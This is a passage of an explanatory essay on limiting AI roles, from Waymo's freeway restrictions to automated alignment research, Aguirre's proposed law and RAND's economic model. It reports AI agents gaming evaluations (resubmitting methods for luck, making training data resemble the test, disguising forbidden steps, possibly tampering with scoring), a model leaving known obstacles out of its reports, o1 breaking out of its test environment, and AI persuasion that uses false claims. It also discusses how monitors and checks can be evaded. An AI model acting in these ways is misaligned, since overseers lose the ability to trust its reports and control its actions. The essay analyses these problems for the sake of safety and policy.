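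Outsiders have found some support for it. Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault began when a wheel came off, a mechanical failure unrelated to the driving software. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars, but its crash rate per mile is falling.

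The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful driver. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on city streets.

The comparison leaves out freeways, so it cannot show whether driverless cars are safe there. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare. Under a common statistical rule, if no crash occurs in *n* miles, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. A company would therefore need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate was below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. It would need more if people have fewer serious crashes per mile on freeways than on streets.

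A driverless car could have a good average safety record on freeways and still be dangerous near closed lanes. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and a driverless car has 0.2 per million on open road. One mile in 10,000 runs beside a closed lane, where the car injures someone every 1,000 miles and a human driver does so every 100,000. These stretches add only 0.1 to the car's rate, bringing it to 0.3 per million miles, which is still 70% lower than the human rate. But the car is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver to workers in the closed lanes. The numbers are invented, but the DMV raised this kind of objection when it cited the construction workers whom the cars might hit.

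Crash statistics also left out the warning signs, since none of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury. Those incidents would have added miles to Waymo's record but no crashes. Because the cars run the same software, several can make the same mistake at the same closure, as seven did on one day in May.

Regulators also could not assume that a software update had solved the problem. Federal investigators are investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

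### Did faster companies pay for their haste?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that caution about safety has helped driverless-car companies succeed in the market. They describe Waymo as the leader in safety and conservative in deploying its cars. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and lost its licence, which they think was a big part of why it fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit.

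Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo's very rich owner could afford to wait. The Cruise case is as much about regulation as about the market, because once California had taken away Cruise's licence, customers didn't have to notice that it was less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor do give regulators some credit, describing the threat of losing a licence as a constant check.

Tesla is the awkward case. When they wrote, they thought its aggressive approach might yet prove costly. In November 2025 its robotaxis still had human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. A year later it was growing faster than Waymo in Texas, going from 42 registered driverless vehicles there in May to more than 1,500 in November while Waymo added 771, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*. Kara Kockelman,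 an engineer at the University of Texas, says both companies started in Austin partly because the state's rules were permissive.

Tesla says its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but that means little without the number of miles they have driven. Waymo estimates that people in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so ordinary drivers there would have about an even chance of driving a combined 210,000 miles without one. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab the day after its launch in Austin. The market may still punish Tesla, but it hasn't yet, and registrations don't show whether the service makes money.

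Waymo doesn't fit the cautious description perfectly either. It returned to freeways within weeks of the May incidents, with a repair that proved inadequate, while planning to reach more than 20 cities by the end of the year. Its decision to stop freeway rides in states that had not asked it to is better support for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Its public affairs manager said in November that trust would largely determine how many people used driverless cars, so the company had commercial reasons to be careful even where the law didn't require it.

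### Why a car's role is easy to limit

Anyone near a driverless car can see what it is doing. When a Waymo tried to get around the highway patrol, somebody filmed it and millions of people watched. A person hit by a car also knows what caused the injury. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still dispute whether recommendation software caused a given harm.

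Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company. The DMV could withdraw Waymo's permission to drive on freeways until Waymo showed that its cars were safe there, without first having to prove that they would eventually kill a road worker.

Regulators can also compare machines with human drivers fairly by the mile, and decades of police records support the comparison. An office agent has no equivalent unit, because one action may be reading a file and the next deleting a database.

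Waymo owns every car it recalled, so it could restrict them without persuading drivers to install anything. All 4,488 cars had the interim restriction by 11 November. A manufacturer that had sold its cars, or a developer that had let people download its model, would have much less power to take back a role it had given the AI.

Waymo could also stay in business under the limit. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing freeways could make trips longer and change what they cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Those drawbacks matter on a journey across Los Angeles, but most of Waymo's customers could still get a ride. If Waymo had offered only freeway rides, the same order would have shut the company down, and it would have had far more reason to fight the order.

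## AI research and advice that people cannot fully check

Anyone nearby can see the mistake when a Waymo drives into closed freeway lanes, but a mistaken report on the safety of a new AI model may look exactly like a correct one. Suppose a company lets an AI read its test results and write that report for the directors, but gives it no way to spend money, change a file or contact anyone else. The AI's role looks tiny judging by its permissions, but if the directors release the model because the report recommends it, and none of them could have found the flaw in the report's reasoning, the AI has in effect made the decision.

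Restricting an AI's permissions reduces *L*, the loss that its role permits, when the AI would have to do the damage itself. An adviser does damage through the people who act on its advice, so *L* depends on their authority. It is far larger if the AI advises a finance minister than if it advises a bank clerk.

### Influence through text alone

An AI can change people's minds even if it is only permitted to exchange text with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. Paid participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

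The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but it still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children by about 21p per person, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

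The AI lost its lead over the debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did, though it was still as persuasive as a coached champion. The limit reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. So a company can make an AI adviser less persuasive by capping how much it writes, but the reader also gets less information.

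Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

The participants were strangers discussing public policy with an AI instructed to persuade them, a situation quite different from that of a laboratory director reading a technical report. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the topic. Its effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that helps little if the director approves a release the same day.

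An adviser can also gain power by being right most of the time, without trying to persuade anyone. Someone who has followed a hundred good recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely, as with the approval prompts in Claude Code. Some of that power goes to the adviser's developer, who can decide which positions it argues for.

### Research that a test can check

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI companies want AIs to do much of it, partly because AI development may become too fast for human safety researchers. People have to trust such an AI more when they cannot check its results without relying on it.

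In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to planted instructions. They chose failures that public tests already measured, so they could check the agents' results.

Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, picked a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and looked for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The agent saw the scores but not the test questions, and could try new methods for up to 48 hours. The program disqualified any method that clearly damaged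 the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The team also kept one test for each failure secret from the agents. The agents' top-scoring method did better than the original model on all ten of these tests.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method, which took them an average of 6.4 hours, beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from their scores, while the researchers could not test their ideas. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score. Chen and colleagues take the result as support for a division of work in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people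 refine what the agents find.

The team found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent made its training data resemble the test or disguised a forbidden step. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts.

The agents did not have to be especially honest, because they could not score their own work or change their code once the monitor had approved it. The secret test served the same purpose as the exchange's records in the Barings case, because the agents could not alter it. But Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

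Their method also needs a test for each failure. There may be no test for a failure that first appears in a more capable model, and one that emerges only after days of independent work could take too long to measure hundreds of times. The tests are only a rough guide to how a model will behave in use.

### Research that only people can judge

Someone has to decide whether an experiment is worth running before it is run, and there is no score to settle the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make this judgement about safety research.

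Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave one proposal at least two points more than the other. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

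Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do by comparing these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% and the worst about 41%, while a coin toss would get 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents' work.

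With only 92 pairs, luck could shift a model's score by about ten points, so the test is a poor way to rank models. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models could not search the web. But *Ideation Arena* (2026), a larger study, found something similar, with 14 AI judges matching experts' preferences between research ideas 60% to 73% of the time.

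The models may improve quickly. One of their mistakes was to favour whichever proposal best answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals came from different questions.

The human researchers' results are more worrying. Before discussion, and counting judgments regardless of confidence, researchers comparing proposals for the same question agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% figure comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected partly because one proposal seemed clearly better. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so even a perfect score would only show that a model could predict what researchers like. If the researchers shared a mistaken view of which projects matter, a model would score better by sharing it.

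### What it costs to keep people in charge

A company could let AIs write code and run experiments but have people choose which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) provide some evidence of what the company would lose by doing this. They set eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

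Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best expert attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. At 2.3 times, it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a result that took an expert 40 hours. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

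The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for another year, a company that left these choices to people would need about 37 times as much computing time. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so the models may be getting faster at matching experts without going far beyond them. The experts also could not use AI to help design their experiments. A person who could take an AI's suggestions and reject the bad ones would presumably lose less.

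Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear scores. If people keep choosing the experiments for such problems, they give up a lot and gain little safety, because the scores would reveal most bad choices anyway. People gain more safety by making the judgements in TASTE themselves, and for now they give up little by doing so, because the models are no better at them.

OpenAI is one example of how strong the pressure to delegate research to AI has become. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. In separate questions, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their coding agents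 for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff.

Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. Success also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

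Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported in September that people still set priorities, assessed results and decided what to release, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. This may be starting to change. For GPT-6 Astra, released that month, the OpenAI researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

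People may lose the ability to check AI work before they stop making the decisions. Infobae reports that in October each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours of agent work, so checking that took a tenth as long would fill more than half of an eight-hour day. If the agents' hours doubled, checking would take over nine hours, and the researcher would have to use fewer agents or check less.

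Skipping checks would be risky because the agents' mistakes are often hard to see. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. A researcher who reads only the agent's summary would miss these problems.

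### Can supervised AIs do safety research?

Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. In a later part of his series on the alignment problem, he divides the research into empirical work, which resembles ordinary science, and conceptual work, which people assess mainly by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about safely automating empirical work because people have a good record of evaluating science. He would then use large numbers of automated empirical researchers to make conceptual work safer to automate, for example by testing methods of supervising AIs and studying how trained behaviour carries over to new situations.

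Carlsmith's first goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This is a lower standard than building a safe superintelligence, and people could still supervise the AI. They might step in only when they noticed a problem. He distinguishes this from a "hand-off", after which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research.

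One argument for Carlsmith's optimism is that anyone who thinks people could solve the alignment problem unaided must also think they could recognise a solution. But he acknowledges that people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know about the colleague, including whether the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. They have less evidence of that kind about an AI, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

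Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry that honest AIs could produce a convincing safety assessment with serious errors that nobody detects, leading a company to release a dangerous model it sincerely believed was safe. They set aside sabotage by the AI and research that everyone knows has failed.

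They give four reasons why this could happen more easily with AI researchers than with human ones. The most important concerns training. An AI might produce 1,000 findings, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers might catch 80 of the errors. If the developer then trains the AI on the reviewers' verdicts, it will learn to avoid those 80 errors but will have no reason to avoid the other 20. It may even learn to turn some detectable errors into undetectable ones. The reviewers would then reject almost nothing, just as they would if the AI had stopped making mistakes.

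The other reasons are that AI errors may not resemble the human errors reviewers know how to spot, that an AI's argument may be too hard for people to evaluate, and that AIs with shared training may make the same mistakes, so agreement between their studies may be very weak evidence that their findings are correct.

Findings that are each likely to be right can still add up to a misleading conclusion. If a safety assessment depends on ten independent findings, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A summary that treated each finding as established would hide that uncertainty.

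Although the two sides reach different conclusions, both want better ways for people to supervise work they cannot check alone, and both hope that good behaviour learned on checkable tasks will carry over to uncheckable ones. They differ over how much to expect from this, and neither has decisive evidence. Chen and colleagues' results support Carlsmith's view of empirical research, but they don't show that success there will make conceptual research safe to automate. The researchers' disagreements in TASTE suggest that it would be hard to tell whether it had.

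Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train AIs to do the hard-to-supervise work reliably. In effect, they are saying that limiting the AI's role is not enough and the AI itself has to be trustworthy.

### Where a narrow role stops replacing trust

An extra term in the earlier worked example shows roughly where this happens. Let *p* now be the chance that an AI gives seriously wrong advice, whether from bad motives or honest error, and let *c* be the chance that people catch it before they act. The role is acceptable if

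*p*(1 − *c*)*L* ≤ *B*

The broad role has a possible loss of 1,000 and a benefit of 5. If people catch 99% of bad advice, they can accept an AI that is wrong up to half the time. If they catch 90%, it can be wrong up to 5% of the time. If they catch none, the limit is 0.5%, the same as for an AI that acts without anyone checking it.

Good checking therefore reduces how much trust an AI's advice requires, as narrow permissions do for its actions. A narrow role cannot replace trust when *c* is low or unknown and a great deal depends on the advice. For Chen and colleagues' agents, *c* was fairly high, at least for the failures their tests measured. For an overall judgement that a new and more capable model is safe, nobody knows *c*. A company could estimate it by planting errors in research and counting how many its reviewers find, but the estimate would be too high if the AI's own errors were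 harder to spot than the planted ones.

People who act on AI advice they cannot check are deferring to the AI, to varying degrees. Redwood Research defines full deference as using and trusting the AI for everything, with no safeguards that would hold if it turned out to be seriously misaligned. Under partial deference, people might keep some weak safeguards and rely on the AI in areas that are hard to check, while doing the work themselves in others. They can also defer completely on some tasks and not on others, and Redwood Research expects this to become important well before full deference.

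Deferring to an AI on only a few tasks may not keep its role small, because those few could carry most of the risk. For example, a company might check 99 pieces of an AI's research and defer only on the hundredth, the judgement that the other 99 together show the model is safe to release.

People may defer to AI anyway, partly because of the competitive pressure mentioned earlier, some of which can already be measured. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2026 that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. A rival that did without AI would need nearly two years to match one year of that progress. Another reason people may defer is that Redwood Research expects safeguards designed to contain a hostile AI to stop working once the AI is capable enough. Redwood would much prefer that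 people bought more time for safety work before deferring.

A company can still reduce *L* by limiting what it does with the advice. For example, it could release the new model to only a few hundred customers, give it few permissions and withdraw it if anything goes wrong. This works for flaws that show up early and do limited damage, but not for a flaw that appears only once the model has more power, or for a decision that nobody can reverse.

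The company also needs a way to tell whether the AI deserves its trust. For Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, published in May 2026, a reporter asked alignment researchers which tests or checklists they used to decide whether an AI was ready to do alignment research, and they said there weren't any.

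## A legal limit on autonomous AI and what it would cost

A company that keeps people in charge of its AI research may fall behind one that defers to AI. A law could put both under the same limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposed such a law, aimed at the most autonomous systems. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He wants governments to prevent superintelligence and strictly control anything close to it.

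### Three properties that are dangerous together

Aguirre considers an AI most dangerous when it combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AI with strong autonomy can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. One with strong generality can handle many kinds of task that it wasn't specifically trained for. One with strong intelligence matches human experts at what it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. A driverless car is autonomous and AlphaFold is intelligent, but neither is general. Aguirre classes GPT-4, a chatbot model from 2023, as general but not expert.

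He calls everything outside the triple combination "Tool AI". The term usually means an AI that informs or assists people without acting on its own, but he also includes driverless cars.

His rules get stricter with each property a system has. Several require a safety case, a documented argument that the system's risk is below a set level.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
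| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | A safety case for some uses |
| Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, human control and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Above either computing cap | Banned | Banned |

Aguirre describes this as closing the gates to artificial general intelligence, but the only outright ban is on exceeding the computing caps. Within those caps, a developer could still build a system strong in all three, but only if it convinced a national authority that the system was safe.

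### Caps, chips and lawsuits

One cap limits the computation that goes into a model to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, more than any developer had used by March 2025. The other limits a running system to 10²⁰ operations a second. Carlsmith has estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ a second, so a system at the cap might match the computing power of 100,000 brains. The caps would do little to stop a company from building something as capable as a person. Aguirre intends them as a backstop against runaway progress to superintelligence.

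Developers would have to count everything that fed into a model. If a small model learned from a large one's output, the large one's training would count too, so a company could not get under the cap by copying a large model into a small one.

Governments could enforce the caps through the chips, because few companies make them. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those used for AI. Each chip would hold a secret key. A regulator could then require the chip to keep renewing a signed permission, restrict which other chips it exchanged data with, and check roughly where it was by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. Aguirre would begin with clusters of about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The United States would pause larger training runs, then negotiate with China and other chip-making countries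 to create an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Courts would make the developer of a highly capable, general and autonomous system pay damages for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence, and executives could face personal liability in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, reliably controllable, or trained and run on less than a tenth of the computing allowed under the cap. Strict liability would make the firm in the earlier worked example bear more of the loss *L*, which would bring its choice of role closer to the one best for society.

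The caps would need regular tightening, and Aguirre concedes that a fixed cap would not stay useful for long. He cites a finding that the computation image-recognition systems need for the same performance falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, after five years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what had taken nearly 10²⁹.

### What the rules would do to a coding agent

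A leading coding agent such as Claude Code in auto mode carries out long tasks without asking, so it has strong autonomy. The model inside it can also draft a contract or explain a blood test, so it has strong generality. In early 2025, Aguirre rated OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, and today's leading models are well ahead of it.

The agent is therefore strong in all three. Its developer would have needed official approval to train the model and would need an approved safety case to sell it. If the training took more than 10²⁷ operations, the product would be illegal.

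Bringing back the approval prompts would not change this, because Aguirre's definition of autonomy covers any system that someone could easily make autonomous, and a user can switch off the prompts in seconds. Narrow permissions would not change it either, since they restrict what an agent can reach, not its abilities. They would count only as evidence that people can control the agent. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says that a guarantee of control should include the probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. A developer could perhaps give such a guarantee for a deny rule that ordinary software enforces, but would struggle to give one for the agent's good judgement.

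The developer could sell something less ambitious, such as a program that suggests the next line of code. In the GitHub data described earlier, such tools raised coding activity much less than agents did, though the difference in their effect on released software was probably smaller.

Aguirre admits that the three properties are hard to separate. Greatly improving a system in one tends to improve it in the others, and a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an agent. If so, his strictest rules would also cover many chatbots that currently only talk.

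*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill before the US Congress from Sanders and Casar, goes further. It would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Autonomy is not part of this test, so the ban could cover a system that only answers questions. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar announced it in September.

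### Why a tool might lose to an agent

Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of tool AI in the early 2010s, used Google Maps as his example. It works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would go on to drive it. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents in any competitive setting.

Part of the argument is economic. People who use an AI for advice want a result, and they would rather get it without doing the work themselves. People are also slow, so the owner of an AI loses more by keeping a person involved as the AI improves. Suppose human checks take 10% of the time a job needs and the AI does the rest. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, the whole job becomes only about nine times as fast, because the checks take as long as before. A rival that dropped the checks would get the full hundredfold gain.

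Gwern's best example is a form of chess in which people team up with computers. In the late 1990s, human players added a great deal by choosing among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, and so will even give better advice. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which examples to study, which experiment to try next and how long to spend on a question. An agent can also always choose to only give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good an adviser as the best tool. This second argument assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and whether agents will learn this is much of what worries safety researchers.

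Many of these choices don't require any power to act outside the computer. For example, a model can spend ten minutes on a hard problem, rather than one, without being allowed to send email. A law that limited only what AIs could do in the world would still allow such choices, though it would hamper systems that learn by running real experiments. Gwern's argument is a stronger objection to Aguirre's rules, because they classify systems by ability, and the internal freedom that makes a model more capable may also make it easier to turn into an agent.

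Developers may not be able to keep AIs from becoming autonomous. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them act more like agents, whatever their developers intend. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. It also notes that companies are building agents on purpose, because customers want them and investors are excited about them.

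### Would companies keep control without a law?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control largely because doing so is profitable. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. They predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and monitoring it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. They think few real jobs depend as heavily on rapid calculation as chess, where they agree that a player can hardly do better than defer to the computer.

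They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI outdid professional fundraisers counts somewhat against the second prediction, but they had already objected that small donations are a poor test because people often give voluntarily.

Narayanan gave his current view in a conference speech, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argues that agents' reliability has lagged behind their ability. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, and always on the same tasks, a company can limit it to those tasks, but if it might fail at any task, the company cannot safely leave it unsupervised on any of them. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while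 reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated and doing high-stakes work.

This is close to the combination that Aguirre wants to restrict, except that Narayanan thinks customers already have reason to avoid it. He also thinks they gain less from automation than Gwern suggests. Coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for it. Gwern would expect companies to automate the remaining work next, but Narayanan expects that work to grow because someone has to direct the AI.

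The original essay's predictions have been partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that if people had to approve every action, they would either approve without checking or lose out to less safe competitors, which is roughly what happened with Claude Code's approval prompts. They expected audits, monitoring and restricted permissions to take over, but one of the October surveys described earlier suggests that many organisations deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

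The business case for control may also weaken as agents improve. An agent that deletes files every week is a bad product, but one that causes a disaster once in ten million tasks could be a very good one, especially if strangers bear most of the loss. Narayanan says that a world in which AIs owned and ran companies would be dystopian even if the AIs were aligned, and that preventing it will take policy and politics. But he and Kapoor reject restricting who can build powerful AI, because they think this would concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

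### RAND's two economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates what society would give up by limiting AI to assisting people. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job a person can, and their number grows with the stock of computers.

In Tool World, output *Y* depends on capital *K*, technology *A* and human workers *H*:

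*Y* = *K*^α × (*AH*)^(1 − α)

Agent World adds *N* agents, each doing the work of ω (omega) people:

*Y* = *K*^α × (*A*(*H* + ω*N*))^(1 − α)

The constant α is 0.35, a standard value, and ω lies between 1 and 10. If agents doubled the effective workforce, output would immediately rise by about 57%, since 2^0.65 is about 1.57. It would rise further as companies invested some of the proceeds.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Hardware prices fall by 15% a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much hardware in 2045 as in 2025. From some date between 2026 and 2030, agents also help increase the number of agents each unit of hardware can run. A dollar in 2045 therefore supports between about 36 and 670 times as many agents as at the start, depending on how strong that effect is.

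Technology improves through research effort *R*, but ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In the form that matches Sytsma's description (the printed equation differs slightly), this is

growth rate of *A* = λ*R* / *A*^φ

where λ (lambda) sets the starting rate and φ (phi) is about 0.45. In Tool World, *R* is the number of human researchers multiplied by a boost of 10% to 90% from their AI tools. In Agent World, agents are researchers themselves, each worth between 1 and 20 people.

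Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different random choice of the uncertain values.

| Economy | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agents therefore add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise that average. The median gap of 2.6 points, sustained for twenty years, would make Agent World's economy only about 1.65 times as large. In 2% of the simulations, Tool World grew slightly faster.

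### How much of the gap comes from the assumptions?

Sytsma assumes that AI safety is solved in Agent World. The agents never cause a disaster or pursue goals of their own, and the economy absorbs them without mass unemployment or political revolt. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits, to weigh against risks the model leaves out.

Tool World barely differs from an economy without AI. Its workforce can grow only as fast as the human population, by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% later. Each simulation also fixes the boost that researchers get from their tools, so the tools of 2045 help them no more than those of 2025. This is a pessimistic assumption about assistive AI. Aguirre's rules would allow driverless cars, superhuman systems for narrow jobs, and even general agents with a good enough safety case, so they should cost less than the gap between Sytsma's two worlds.

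Agent World is correspondingly generous, since its agents can replace people in any job. In the study of programmers discussed earlier, AI was a poor substitute for human effort, which limited the gains. Agents that could also do the human part would avoid that limit, but nobody knows when they will be able to. The simulation results depended most on how many agents a unit of hardware can run. Sytsma used a range for this number in which the highest value is 1,000 times the lowest.

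One finding seems to weaken the case for a compromise that allows limited use of AI agents in research. In simulations where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth improved only marginally. Where they made up 90% or more, Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 was far larger, though the report gives it variously as 15, 25 and 30 percentage points a year or more. Sytsma concludes that partial use of agents in research may capture only a fraction of the benefits. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and only a huge research workforce can more than offset that.

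Much of this jump is arithmetic. The number of human researchers is the same in every simulation, so if an agent does as much research as a person, a 50% share of agents doubles the total effort compared with humans alone, and a 90% share multiplies it by ten. Raising the share from 10% to 50% adds slightly less than the effort of the whole human research workforce, and raising it from 50% to 90% adds eight times that workforce's effort. The simulations with the highest shares were also those in which agents were cheap and plentiful, so agents were also filling factories and offices. The finding therefore doesn't show that a government could get the same jump by raising the share of agents in its laboratories.

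The model also treats all research alike. A government might let agents do research that a reliable test can check, while keeping people in charge of the rest. Growth would then depend on how much the human-led research delayed everything else, which the simulations cannot show.

### The price of restraint

Sytsma also calculates that, counting only the years to 2045, the safety benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's current output to make up for its slower growth. The lower figure is for a society that strongly dislikes risk. Both figures are surprisingly small for an economy that might have been 3.6 times as large, because most of the extra output arrives late and Sytsma discounts the future at 8% a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for about 21 cents today. If the gap in growth continued after 2045, the required benefits would rise to between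 2.4 and 7.7 years of output.

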